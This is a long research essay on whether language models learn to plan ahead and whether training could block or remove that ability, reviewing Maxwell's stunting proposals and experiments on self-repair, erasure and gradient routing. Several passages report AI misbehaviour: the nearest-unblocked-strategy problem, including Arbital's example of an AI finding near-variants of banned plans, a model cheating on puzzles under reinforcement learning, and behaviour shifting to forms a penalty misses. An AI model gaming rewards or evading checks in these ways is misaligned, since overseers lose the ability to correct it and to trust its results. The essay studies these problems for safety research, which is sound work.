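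Comparisons that do include interventions suggest that further training strengthens planning but doesn't create it. Maar and colleagues tested nearly all their models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned versions rhymed better and generally scored higher on the planning measures. But the untuned versions also filled in the intended rhyme more often than chance, and steering them towards a different noun changed which article they used. The same two Gemma models responded to steering at the line break before and after tuning, so that mechanism must have developed before tuning.

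Hanna and Ameisen found that the effect of instruction tuning depends on the task. The original Qwen 3 models were slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing "an" in prompts about professions. The tuned models were much better at choosing "is" when a subtraction left one animal, although the original models could also do the subtraction. They think this reflects the training data, since the profession prompts resemble ordinary text and instruction tuning includes a lot of arithmetic.

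The original models are therefore the better evidence about next-token prediction, and they do choose articles by looking ahead. They are still an imperfect test, because recent models' training text may include writing by earlier chat models. A model trained on that text would still be learning to predict the next token, but some of the text would come from models that had been trained to plan.

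## Proposals to train lookahead away, and the reply that it would move elsewhere

Some models evidently learn from ordinary next-token training to look a word ahead when they choose between "a" and "an". In a 2020 post, Maxwell asked how developers might remove the reward for lookahead. They could give the model a different prediction task, or they could keep the task and add a rule that cancels whatever part of the training favours lookahead. He wrote five versions of this rule, mostly to fix faults he had found himself. A Ray replied that even a rule that worked would only change which kind of lookahead the model learned.

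### Filling in hidden words

Google trained BERT, a 2018 language model, by hiding words in a text and having the model fill them in from the words on both sides. In the cheese poem, BERT would see "Cheddar is", a blank, and then "Unless you let it get too old". It wouldn't need to forecast a rhyme because "old" is already there. Maxwell expected this kind of training to give a model less reason to look ahead.

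A model trained to fill in hidden words would still have some reason to look ahead. If training hides each word with a probability of 0.15, then "old" is also missing in 15 per cent of the cases where "marigold" is, and forecasting "old" could still help the model predict "marigold". Maxwell himself made an exception for the moves of strong chess players. A player often chooses a move because of threats that the opponent then avoids, so the reasons for the move never appear in the record of the game. A model might have to search for those reasons even if it could see every later move.

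The masked diffusion models that solved star graphs are another reason for doubt, because they also learn by filling in blanks. When only part of the answer is hidden, the network probably learns from shorter versions of the problem, as in Frydenlund's variants. Masked-word training may therefore reduce the reward for lookahead while making lookahead easier to learn.

A Ray pointed out that next-token prediction and BERT's training differ only in which words they hide. Next-token prediction hides everything after a certain point, BERT's training hides scattered words, and developers can mix the two. A Ray's intuition was that a model writes better the more often its training hides all of the later text. If so, developers who wanted a model that writes well would have to put back much of the training that rewards lookahead.

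Maxwell hoped that a BERT-like model might write better than GPT because it could revise. A model that describes an aircraft from left to right can design the wings to fit an engine it has already described, but it can't go back and change the engine. An outside program could keep many drafts, use the model to alter and recombine them, and select the most plausible. A Ray doubted that either BERT's or GPT's training teaches editing, which also requires deciding what to cut and how long the replacement should be.

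### Skipping the updates that favour lookahead

Maxwell called his other remedy stunting, a term from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes stunting as limiting what an AI can do, such as by restricting its information. According to the summary, developers may struggle to limit an AI enough to avoid danger while keeping it useful. Maxwell applied the idea to training, aiming to limit one ability and leave the rest.

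In the simplest version, the training program uses beam search before each weight update to work out what the beam-amplified model would predict. If that model gives the actual next word a higher probability than the ordinary model does, the program skips the update.

A small made-up case shows the effect. Suppose that only three words can follow "Cheddar is".

| | orange | marigold | pale |
|---|---|---|---|
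| Ordinary model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Beam-amplified model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| How often authors write it | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

"Pale" rhymes with many words, but suppose each leads to a fairly improbable line. Beam search looks for the most probable lines, so it doesn't raise the probability of "pale".

The network produces a score for each word and converts the scores into probabilities. When an author writes a word, gradient descent on the log loss raises that word's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other word's score in proportion to its own probability. Averaged over many texts, the update is the true frequencies f minus the model's probabilities p:

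$$f - p = (-0.3,\ +0.1,\ +0.2).$$

"Marigold" is the only word that the beam-amplified model rates higher than the ordinary model does, so the program skips every text containing it. The remaining texts give

$$0.3 \times (0.4, -0.3, -0.1) + 0.3 \times (-0.6, -0.3, 0.9) = (-0.06,\ -0.18,\ +0.24).$$

The score for "marigold" now falls, although it was already too low. Log loss leads a model to the true frequencies only if every word counts as often as it occurs, and the skip rule leaves out words that beam search favours. The score would probably keep falling until "marigold" was too improbable for beam search to favour. The program would then stop skipping the word, and ordinary updates would push its score back up. The score would end up hovering around the point where beam search stops favouring "marigold", even though authors use the word 40 per cent of the time.

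Maxwell expected the rule's only drawback to be longer training, and only to the extent that lookahead had been a problem. The loss of accuracy seems more serious. The added time could also be considerable, because the program has to run beam search even for updates it doesn't skip. With a beam width of 10 and a range of ten words, the search takes 91 forward passes at each position, one for the first word and ten for each of the other nine.

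### Penalising or balancing agreement with beam search

Maxwell's next version adds a penalty to the loss that pushes the model away from whatever the beam-amplified model predicts. He gave no formula, but one simple choice, with b for the beam-amplified model's probabilities, would be

$$-\sum_w f_w \log p_w + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_w b_w \log p_w .$$

The first sum is the ordinary log loss, and the second grows as the model gives more probability to the words that b favours. If we hold b fixed, the total is lowest when the model predicts 0.15 for "orange", 0.35 for "marigold" and 0.50 for "pale". Because beam search gives "pale" so little probability, the model would greatly overestimate how often authors write it, which is 30 per cent of the time.

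A Ray had seen something like this in practice. Training a model to shift probability from its most likely word to the next most likely one had proved very hard. Training objectives meant to do this tended to even out all the probabilities, or to move probability to a long tail of bad answers.

Maxwell saw a different danger, that the penalty might create the lookahead it was supposed to prevent. The best predictions under the penalty depend on b, which isn't in the network's input. To avoid matching beam search's prediction of "marigold", the network has to predict that beam search would favour the word, and it might learn to do so by running a beam search internally. Maxwell thought skipping updates was probably safer but suspected it had the same basic problem. Under the skip rule, the words that beam search promotes never count, so a network that could identify them would predict the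 remaining training texts better.

His third version is meant to reward neither beam search nor its opposite. The program tracks how far each update moves the model towards or away from the beam-amplified model, and rescales the updates so that the average movement is about zero. Maxwell suggested balancing both the number of updates in each direction and their typical size. Training would be faster than under the skip rule because the program would discard less text.

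However, the average can be zero even when training rewards lookahead in some kinds of text. Suppose ordinary training would move the model towards the beam-amplified model by 0.2 in verse and away from it by 0.2 in news stories, where beam search selects stock phrases over the facts a reporter writes. If the training text contains equal amounts of each, the average is already zero and the rule changes nothing. A network that can tell verse from news can then learn to look ahead in verse.

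The program could balance each kind of text separately, but somebody would have to choose the kinds. A network might distinguish rhyming verse from free verse, or a sonnet's last couplet from the rest of the poem. Balancing every exact context separately isn't practical either, since most long passages occur only once.

### A wider beam and a trained opponent

Beam search keeps only a few completions, so most words don't begin any of them. Maxwell noticed that a model could still gain by looking ahead for those words, so his fourth version tries to cover them. It compares the model with a beam of unlimited width, which the program would approximate by sampling many continuations. He wasn't sure how to do this concretely.

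With an unlimited beam, the rule may have no movement in the model's predictions to balance, because averaging over all of the model's own forecasts only gives back the original ones.

The program can avoid this by giving probable continuations extra weight. Suppose one word has a single continuation with a probability of 0.4, and another has six with a probability of 0.1 each. By total probability, the second word leads by 0.6 to 0.4. If the program squares each probability before adding, the totals become 0.16 and 0.06, and the first word gets about 73 per cent of the weight. Squaring favours words with one very likely continuation over words with many less likely ones. Any such weighting represents one kind of lookahead, and the rule would not affect other kinds.

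The fifth version replaces beam search with a second network, the lookahead amplifier. Developers would train it to improve the ordinary model's predictions by looking ahead in any way it could, then balance the ordinary model's updates against the amplifier's predictions. They might retrain it from time to time, because different kinds of lookahead could work best at different stages. The amplifier would stay attached in the finished system to restore the lost accuracy.

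Maxwell also wanted developers to check during training that adding lookahead still improved the ordinary model. If it stopped helping, the model might have learned to look ahead for itself. He suggested running this check with a form of lookahead that the stunting didn't use, so that the model wouldn't be tested on the same form it was trained against.

The rule also blocks more ordinary learning as the amplifier becomes more accurate. If the amplifier predicted the true frequencies of the three words, the direction towards it would be (−0.3, +0.1, +0.2), which is the entire ordinary update. Cancelling movement in that direction would stop the model from learning anything in that context.

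To avoid this, the amplifier should improve predictions only through lookahead, which is hard to arrange. On two of their three tasks, Du and colleagues' network used its sampled continuations mainly as room for extra computation. Stunting a model against such an amplifier would stop it from learning things unrelated to the future. Such an amplifier would also make Maxwell's check unreliable, because the added computation can keep improving predictions after the ordinary model has learned to look ahead.

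### The nearest unblocked strategy

Maxwell recognised a more general difficulty with these repairs, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, had called the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a system that prefers some action X and whose programmers add a penalty P that they believe excludes everything like X. The system may then prefer X′, the option most similar to X that doesn't trigger P.

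In Arbital's example, programmers repeatedly patch an AI whose goal is to make people happy, and each patch works until the AI can think of more options. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and after they penalise all the listed drugs, it considers inventing a new one. Later patches lead it to consider building a machine to administer heroin, paying people to administer it, and advertising the drug.

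Arbital lists conditions under which to expect this. There must be a search that can find a similar X′ meeting the same criterion when X is blocked. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list everything close to X, and the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet these conditions. If a program must avoid the centre square, its programmers can check the other eight and confirm that none is nearly equivalent to it.

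In next-token training, gradient descent searches for a network that lowers log loss. It doesn't plan or look for loopholes, but the problem can arise without either. Arbital gives the example of a poor chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If the programmers forbid that, it may well move the queen to the left edge for the same reason. The other conditions also hold, since a network has a huge number of possible circuits and the ones that look ahead can't be identified from its outputs.

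Arbital recommends that an AI choose from a set of approved strategies, rather than from every conceivable strategy except those on a forbidden list. This seems hard to do for circuits, because developers can't list the acceptable ones in advance. Myopic training is closer to the noughts-and-crosses case, because researchers can identify and block every route by which the loss at a later position reaches an earlier one. But it doesn't affect lookahead within a single position.

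Maxwell thought the problem was fairly tractable here. When the beam-amplified model predicts better, the rule removes the reward for that improvement, no matter how the network produces it. The rule does not remove the reward where other kinds of lookahead would improve prediction, and A Ray's reply addressed those cases.

### The null space of beam search

A Ray expected that a model prevented from matching the beam-search distribution would learn to look ahead or ponder "in the null space of beam search". In linear algebra, the null space of an operation is the set of inputs it maps to zero. A Ray used the phrase informally, but it is exact in the three-word case.

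The beam-amplified probabilities minus the ordinary ones are (−0.15, +0.15, 0), so the beam direction is d = (−1, +1, 0). To measure how far an update u moves the scores in this direction, we multiply the matching entries of d and u and add the results, written d · u. The null space contains every update for which d · u = 0, which are the updates that change the scores of "orange" and "marigold" by the same amount, whatever they do to "pale".

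For the ordinary update, d · u is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. To remove the movement towards the beam-amplified model, we subtract the part of the update that lies along d:

$$(-0.3,\ 0.1,\ 0.2) - \frac{0.4}{2}\,(-1,\ 1,\ 0) = (-0.1,\ -0.1,\ +0.2).$$

The score for "pale" still rises by 0.2. A network that added up the many possible lines rhyming with "pale" would raise that score, and training would reward the change in full. Maxwell's rescaling gives the same result more slowly. If the program shrinks the updates towards the beam-amplified model until they balance the updates away from it, the average update is (−0.025, −0.025, +0.049), which has the same direction and about a quarter of the size.

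The permitted updates can achieve a lot. If training continues with the beam direction fixed, the model's probabilities settle at 0.47 for "orange", 0.23 for "marigold" and 0.30 for "pale".

| Predictions | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model before training | 1.33 |
| Beam-amplified model | 1.25 |
| After training with the beam direction blocked | 1.17 |
| True frequencies | 1.09 |

Blocking the beam direction leaves about 65 per cent of the possible improvement available, roughly twice what the beam-amplified model offered. This is only an illustration, because in a real model the beam direction would change during training. But a real model also has far more directions left over. Three scores can change relative to one another in only two independent directions, while the scores for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can change in 49,999, so blocking one leaves 49,998.

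A developer could block more directions, but the model also uses each one to learn ordinary facts. With both directions blocked in the three-word case, the model's probabilities would stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 however many texts it read, so it couldn't learn how often people who write about cheese use the word "pale".

The rule also blocks heuristics that Maxwell didn't mind. If the network stored the fact that "orange" is hard to rhyme, its predictions would move from "orange" towards "marigold", just as they would if it searched for rhymes. Stunting acts on the predictions, so it cancels both changes. It can therefore block a harmless heuristic in one context while training still rewards search in another.

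The three-word case supports only part of A Ray's claim. It shows that a reward remains for predictions beam search wouldn't make, but the network could earn that reward just as well by storing a frequency for "pale" as by looking ahead, so the case doesn't show whether the network would search.

### Other words, other algorithms and other places

A Ray replied that lookahead would move to other outputs. The network would stop using lookahead to choose "marigold" over "orange" and instead use it to raise the probability of "pale". Every version of stunting that compares the model with a particular amplifier is vulnerable to this, because the amplifier can't represent every useful forecast.

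Lookahead could also continue through a different algorithm that gives the same outputs. If developers found a beam-search circuit inside a network and removed it, the network might relearn the same predictions some other way. Stunting handles this case fairly well, because it cancels the reward for those predictions whatever algorithm produces them. A stored rule about rhymes would have worried Maxwell less as a replacement. He was more concerned about searches that hardly resemble lookahead. A model trained on descriptions of a newly discovered animal might predict them better by working out what the animal must be like, and it could do that with an internal genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidates and selects among them.

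Finally, the computation could move elsewhere. A network might do the forecasting at an earlier position and retrieve the result through attention. It might also learn a lookahead circuit from texts where the rule doesn't apply and then run it everywhere, because every position uses the same weights. A network that can loop its layers or write intermediate text has even more places to do the forecasting. A Ray thought that any pondering raised the same concern about mesa-optimisation. A rule that compares only the final probabilities doesn't limit how many steps the network takes to reach them.

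Maxwell's fifth version deliberately moves lookahead search out of the network and into an amplifier that developers can see and switch off. Whether moving it counts as failure therefore depends on where it goes.

### What partial stunting could still achieve

Maxwell didn't think stunting had to be complete. He regarded mesa-optimisation as a matter of degree, so he focused on how refined an internal search became and how readily the network used it in new settings. A crude search might run many times without harm. He worried more about a network becoming good at search before it had acquired the right aims, and thought even imperfect limits on search would make this less likely.

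This argument has some force because a general search routine takes up capacity that the model could use for something else. Suppose a routine would lower the average loss by 0.03, and the capacity it takes up could otherwise lower the loss by 0.02. Training then favours the routine. If stunting halves the routine's benefit to 0.015, training favours the other use, so partial stunting can remove a general routine completely. But if the original benefit were 0.06, half of it would be 0.03, and the routine would survive. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for a large model.

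Maxwell also hoped that the external amplifier would make up for whatever accuracy the model lost. He thought the combined system might even predict better than an ordinary model, because the amplifier could learn kinds of lookahead that are hard for a transformer to learn. The results from multi-token prediction make this more plausible than it was in 2020, since they show that ordinary training can fail to produce lookahead that would reduce the loss. But the amplifier would have to run whenever somebody used the model, and Du and colleagues' version was very slow.

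An outside search is easier to inspect and control. Developers know its criterion and can weaken it by narrowing the beam, without retraining. Maxwell feared that an internal search with an unknown criterion might look for ways to attack the software around it, which a program that only looks for plausible text is very unlikely to do. He accepted the objection that the system as a whole still searches and could still produce harmful plans.

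### What relocation and removal would each require

Lookahead can move only if the constraint leaves some reward for it, as the beam direction does for "pale". The network also needs enough layers to compute it, and computing it must take fewer resources than storing the answer. Gradient descent must also be able to reach it by small steps that each lower the loss. The star graphs show that gradient descent can fail to do so even when the reward is large. Lookahead can move more easily in a network that already has it, because training only has to adapt an existing circuit. Stunting is therefore more likely to work from the beginning of training than on a finished model.

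A constraint removes lookahead only if the remaining reward for a lookahead circuit, added up across all the text where it could help, is worth less than the capacity the circuit uses. Unlike the penalty version, the constraint must also not reward the network for predicting the amplifier. Developers also have to avoid restoring the reward later. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers rewards planning again, and stunting during next-token training does not remove that new reward.

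A Ray considered the stunting proposals unexplored, enormously complex and poorly understood. They require generating text during training, which A Ray had seen almost only in reinforcement learning, a method known for instability and inefficiency. A Ray still thought that penalties of this general kind deserved more study, and suggested building a case where a network definitely learns an internal search. Researchers could then measure whether a remedy prevents it.

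Maxwell proposed using the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of towns. Suppose a driver on a straight road has to visit towns 2 km east, 3 km west and 8 km east of the start, without returning to it. Going to the nearest unvisited town each time makes the trip 18 km long, while starting with the western town makes it 14 km. To predict the first town on the best route, a model has to take the later ones into account. Maxwell expected GPT models to use heuristics where they could, so he suggested problems with little structure for a heuristic to use, and training that starts with easy cases and gets gradually harder. Researchers could then train a second network on the same routes with stunting, and look inside it to see whether it had stopped searching or had learned to search differently.

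## Evidence on whether blocked computation moves or disappears

Nobody appears to have tested stunting. Searches up to December 2026 found no experiment that trained a language model under any of Maxwell's five versions, or that balanced a model's updates against some other lookahead amplifier. The searches could have missed unpublished work or papers that use different terms. The existing evidence comes from researchers who blocked something other than lookahead, by removing parts of a network, erasing information from it, penalising its outputs or controlling which weights each text could change.

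### Half of the travelling-salesman test

Maxwell's travelling-salesman test needs one network that looks ahead when it chooses the next city, and another that learns from the same routes under stunting. Route planning suits this test because greedy choices work badly. Always going to the nearest unvisited city gives routes 17 to 25 per cent longer than the best ones, according to figures in *An Efficient Graph Convolutional Network Technique for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (2019).

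Researchers have since built something close to the unstunted network. *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder* (2023) introduced LEHD, which learns from stretches of optimal routes. At each step it receives the starting city, the current city and the unvisited ones, and predicts the next city, much as a language model predicts the next token of an existing text. *Self-Improvement for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) reports that LEHD's routes are 0.6 to 3.3 per cent longer than the best ones when it takes its top choice at every step.

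Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, looked for signs of planning inside LEHD, a neural routing solver. Their probes identified the city it would choose two steps ahead about 80 per cent of the time, and still recovered some information about its route four or five steps ahead. They then took steps with a top-ranked next city and a runner-up, and had LEHD continue from the runner-up to see which cities followed. Back at the original step, they strengthened the signals that marked those later cities as upcoming, without changing the signals for either candidate. LEHD's preference shifted towards the runner-up. Random changes of the same size had no such effect, and neither did changes to cities much further along the route.

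So a network can learn to use forecasts of later steps just from predicting the next step of recorded routes. But LEHD has a separate position for every city, as the chess network has for every square, so a language model that reads routes as text might not learn to do this. Askari and colleagues also studied two networks that had learned route planning from reward, and found much less information about later cities in them. Those networks also differ from LEHD in design, so the training method may not explain the gap.

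The test still lacks the stunted network, and plain beam search would amplify it poorly. In the earlier example of a driver with towns 2 km east, 3 km west and 8 km east of the start, going to the nearest town each time leaves an 11 km leg at the end. Beam search multiplies probabilities, and any model gives the last town a probability of 1 because no other town is left. The long leg therefore doesn't lower the route's score, and nothing in the search favours the better first town. An experimenter would need an amplifier that scores routes by length, or a trained one as in Maxwell's fifth version.

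Longer routes would show that the constraint had affected the outputs, but not whether lookahead had moved or disappeared, because stunting blocks stored rules as well as searches. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the probes and the steering on the stunted network. If later cities no longer influenced any choice, lookahead would have disappeared. If they still influenced choices on which the amplifier and the ordinary network agree, it would have moved to other outputs. It might also appear in different layers, or in a form that the original probes can't detect.

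A further measurement could show when the two networks diverge. In *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish the next city on the best route from a nearby but wrong one. The probe for LEHD's last layer ranked such pairs correctly about 86 per cent of the time, while a probe on another solver's unprocessed input did no better than chance. LEHD reached its highest score almost at the start of training. The probes don't show that LEHD uses the information, but the early peak suggests that stunting would have to begin with the first updates.

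### Compensation without retraining

Developers who found a lookahead circuit might remove it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied how a network responds immediately after part of it is disabled in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They gave a seven-billion-parameter language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts and measured how much the score of the model's top answer fell.

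When a layer was blocked, the score of the leading word often fell by much less than the layer had been contributing. A later attention layer contributed more, and other late layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. These changes were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

The weights never changed, so whatever compensated for the damage was already in the network. Training hadn't prepared the network for missing parts either, since it didn't use dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues could only guess why the network had backups. One possibility they raised is that gradient descent itself occasionally breaks a component, which would make backups useful during training.

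Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and tested the models on ordinary text rather than factual prompts. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the right word, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found such compensation in several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

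Some of this compensation requires no backup. Before making its prediction, a transformer divides its state by a measure of the state's size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If the right word has a score of 15 and the division enlarges it by 2 per cent, the score rises by 0.3, which would account for all the compensation in the example. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect might explain about 30 per cent of the self-repair they measured.

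Another part may come from layers that routinely reverse some of each other's contributions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. This happens even when nothing has been removed, and the reversal grows with the size of the contribution. Suppose a layer adds 1.0 to a word's score and the next layer subtracts 0.2. Removing the first layer's contribution also removes the reversal, so the score falls by only 0.8, although no other part of the model has taken over the first layer's role. In one model, OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5 per cent of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21 per cent, so the model learns it during training.

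These experiments test whether a computation can continue in another part of the network, but only at run time. Stunting instead leaves every part in place and changes what training rewards. If a network still looks ahead after researchers cut out a circuit and retrain it, they can't conclude that retraining moved the lookahead unless they also tested the network between the cut and the retraining.

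### Erased information that a new probe can read

Stunting with a trained amplifier closely resembles training a network to hide information from an opponent. In 2018, Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg trained networks to classify short texts while a second network learned to predict facts about the author, such as gender or age, from the first network's internal state. Training rewarded the first network for making those predictions fail. The opponent's accuracy fell to chance, but a new classifier, trained afterwards on the same internal states, predicted the facts well above chance.

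The information had survived in a form that the adversary used in training couldn't detect. Maxwell's fifth version could fail in the same way, because it also trains a network against a single adversary. He proposes retraining the amplifier from time to time and monitoring the model with a kind of lookahead that the stunting doesn't use. Both are sensible precautions, and the monitoring serves the same purpose as Elazar and Goldberg's new classifier.

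Linear erasure edits a model's activations so that no linear probe can recover a concept, but a nonlinear probe may still recover it. Suppose that one number in the network's state is 0 for singular nouns and either −1 or +1, equally often, for plural ones. A linear probe's output shifts in opposite directions for −1 and +1, so it minimizes log loss by giving singular and plural even odds every time. A probe that squares the number first gets every case right. Later layers can do similar arithmetic, so the network may still use a concept that no linear probe can recover.

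Removing knowledge from a finished model has had similar results. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier researchers had restored supposedly removed abilities by training on a tiny number of examples, and that some had concluded that models bypass an unwanted concept more easily than they lose it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) adds that training on an unrelated task can sometimes be enough to restore an ability. Abilities that return so easily were probably still in the model.

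These results are evidence that a constraint can change how a network carries out a computation without removing it, but they may overstate that risk for lookahead. An author's gender affects the words in the text, so a network that processes those words for another purpose will almost inevitably retain some information about gender. A forecast of a later word isn't in the input, so the network has to compute it with layers and weights that could do something else. The forecast is therefore less likely to persist once training stops rewarding it.

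### Penalties on particular words

Maxwell's penalty version most resembles unlikelihood training, which Sean Welleck and colleagues proposed in 2019 to stop models from repeating themselves. It adds a penalty to the ordinary log loss for each word c in a set C of unwanted words, usually those that have already appeared in the passage:

$$-\log p(x_t) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\big(1 - p(c)\big).$$

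The penalty is 0.69α if the model gives an unwanted word a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11α if the probability is 0.1. Training therefore pushes down hardest on the unwanted words with the highest probabilities.

Models trained this way repeated themselves less. But Welleck and colleagues measured repetition in the text, and their results don't show whether the underlying tendency had disappeared. The network might have lost the circuits that make a phrase more probable each time it occurs, or kept them and learned to suppress their effect in a later layer, and the outputs would look much the same in either case.

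Unlikelihood training also can't test Maxwell's fear that a penalty would teach a network to search. The unwanted words are already in the text, so a network can identify them from the context without computing what beam search would favour.

A Ray's expectation about lookahead has a clearer parallel in reinforcement learning. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that penalising some forms of an unwanted behaviour moved it into forms the penalty didn't cover.

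### When one route closes

Myopic training is closer to stunting than any of these methods are, because it removes a reward during training and lets gradient descent continue without it. But it blocks a route inside the network, whereas stunting blocks a change in the predictions. Rofin and colleagues applied the constraint that Wu and colleagues had tested. In the Majority task, the computation took another route through the network, using weights shared between positions. In Conditioned Majority, it failed to develop properly.

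### Confining a computation and deleting it

Gradient routing is the best evidence that training can prevent blocked computation from moving elsewhere in the network. Cloud and colleagues let the network learn the unwanted ability, but apply the weight updates from selected text only to a part of the network that they can later delete. They restrict only the gradients, so the whole network still runs on every text.

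They tried this on a language model with 700 million weights and chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". When the model had to predict one of these tokens, they sent the updates to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons at first raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages. The researchers then trained the model briefly on web pages to repair it, and on two of the biology texts to see whether the lost knowledge would return. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on biology, but only 0.03 higher on web pages.

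When the researchers left the 20 chosen tokens out of the calculation, the loss on biology was still 0.17 higher, so the deleted neurons must have held knowledge that helped to predict other words too. In another model, they confined only the word "California" to a single number in the network's state, but "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number.

Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. A feature learned in the confined part also helps predict related text on which updates are unrestricted. This reduces the error on that text, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same feature. For example, if the confined part has already raised the correct word's probability from 0.1 to 0.8, log loss's push on the remaining weights falls from 0.9 to 0.2. As this explanation predicts, the effect did not appear in a comparison design where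 the confined part and its ordinary counterpart never ran together on the same text.

Gradient routing lets the model use the ability to lower its loss during training and removes it afterwards, when gradient descent is no longer updating the model in ways that could replace it. Stunting lacks this protection. It keeps the model's predictions poor wherever lookahead would have improved them, so the loss keeps rewarding any permitted change that would help.

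Relearning can test whether a deleted ability is really gone. Shilov and colleagues used an improved form of gradient routing to confine biology knowledge to part of a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. After deleting that part, they measured how much biology text the model needed before its loss on biology returned to the baseline. They compared this amount with the amounts needed by models that had never seen the biology articles and by one whose biology knowledge they had tried to remove after training.

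| How the researchers removed biology | Text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model to scramble its knowledge | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to part of the network, then deleting that part | 92 million tokens |

By this measure, deleting the confined part worked about as well as never teaching the subject. The fine-tuned model recovered seven times faster, presumably because it still held much of the knowledge. Confinement slowed learning of other subjects by about 6 per cent. In smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. These models are tiny by present standards, so the trend may not continue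 in larger ones.

Ward and colleagues applied the idea to behaviour. They added two sets of neurons to a model with eight billion weights and used reinforcement learning to train it on arithmetic puzzles that it could also pass by cheating. When a monitor detected cheating, only one set of neurons learned from that attempt. With both sets active, up to 38 per cent of the model's attempts involved the kind of cheating that the monitor recognised. After the researchers deleted the set that had learned from the detected cheating, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Deletion alone doesn't explain the drop in cheating, because when both sets learned from every attempt, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time after the same deletion.

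Confinement has to begin before the network acquires the ability. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied the same kind of gradient restriction to a model that had already finished training. The restriction kept new hazardous knowledge out of the original parts but left the hazardous knowledge already there in place. The researchers needed further training methods to move some of that knowledge and a separate clean-up to remove the rest.

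Developers could combine gradient routing with Maxwell's first version of stunting. Whenever the beam-amplified model gave the actual next word a higher probability, the training program would send the update to a removable part of the network instead of skipping it. If absorption worked for lookahead as it does for virology, that part would also take over forecasts that beam search doesn't make, and deleting it would remove them.

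That is a large assumption, because knowledge of viruses is tied to certain words, while lookahead can help with almost any subject. The closest experiment to a test on a general skill used a simple game. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to walk to either of two kinds of square on a grid, and confined the updates for each kind to a separate module. They could then make the network seek only one kind by relying on that kind's module. But both modules needed the ability to navigate the grid, so the experiment separated the two destinations while the navigation skill remained in whichever module the researchers kept.
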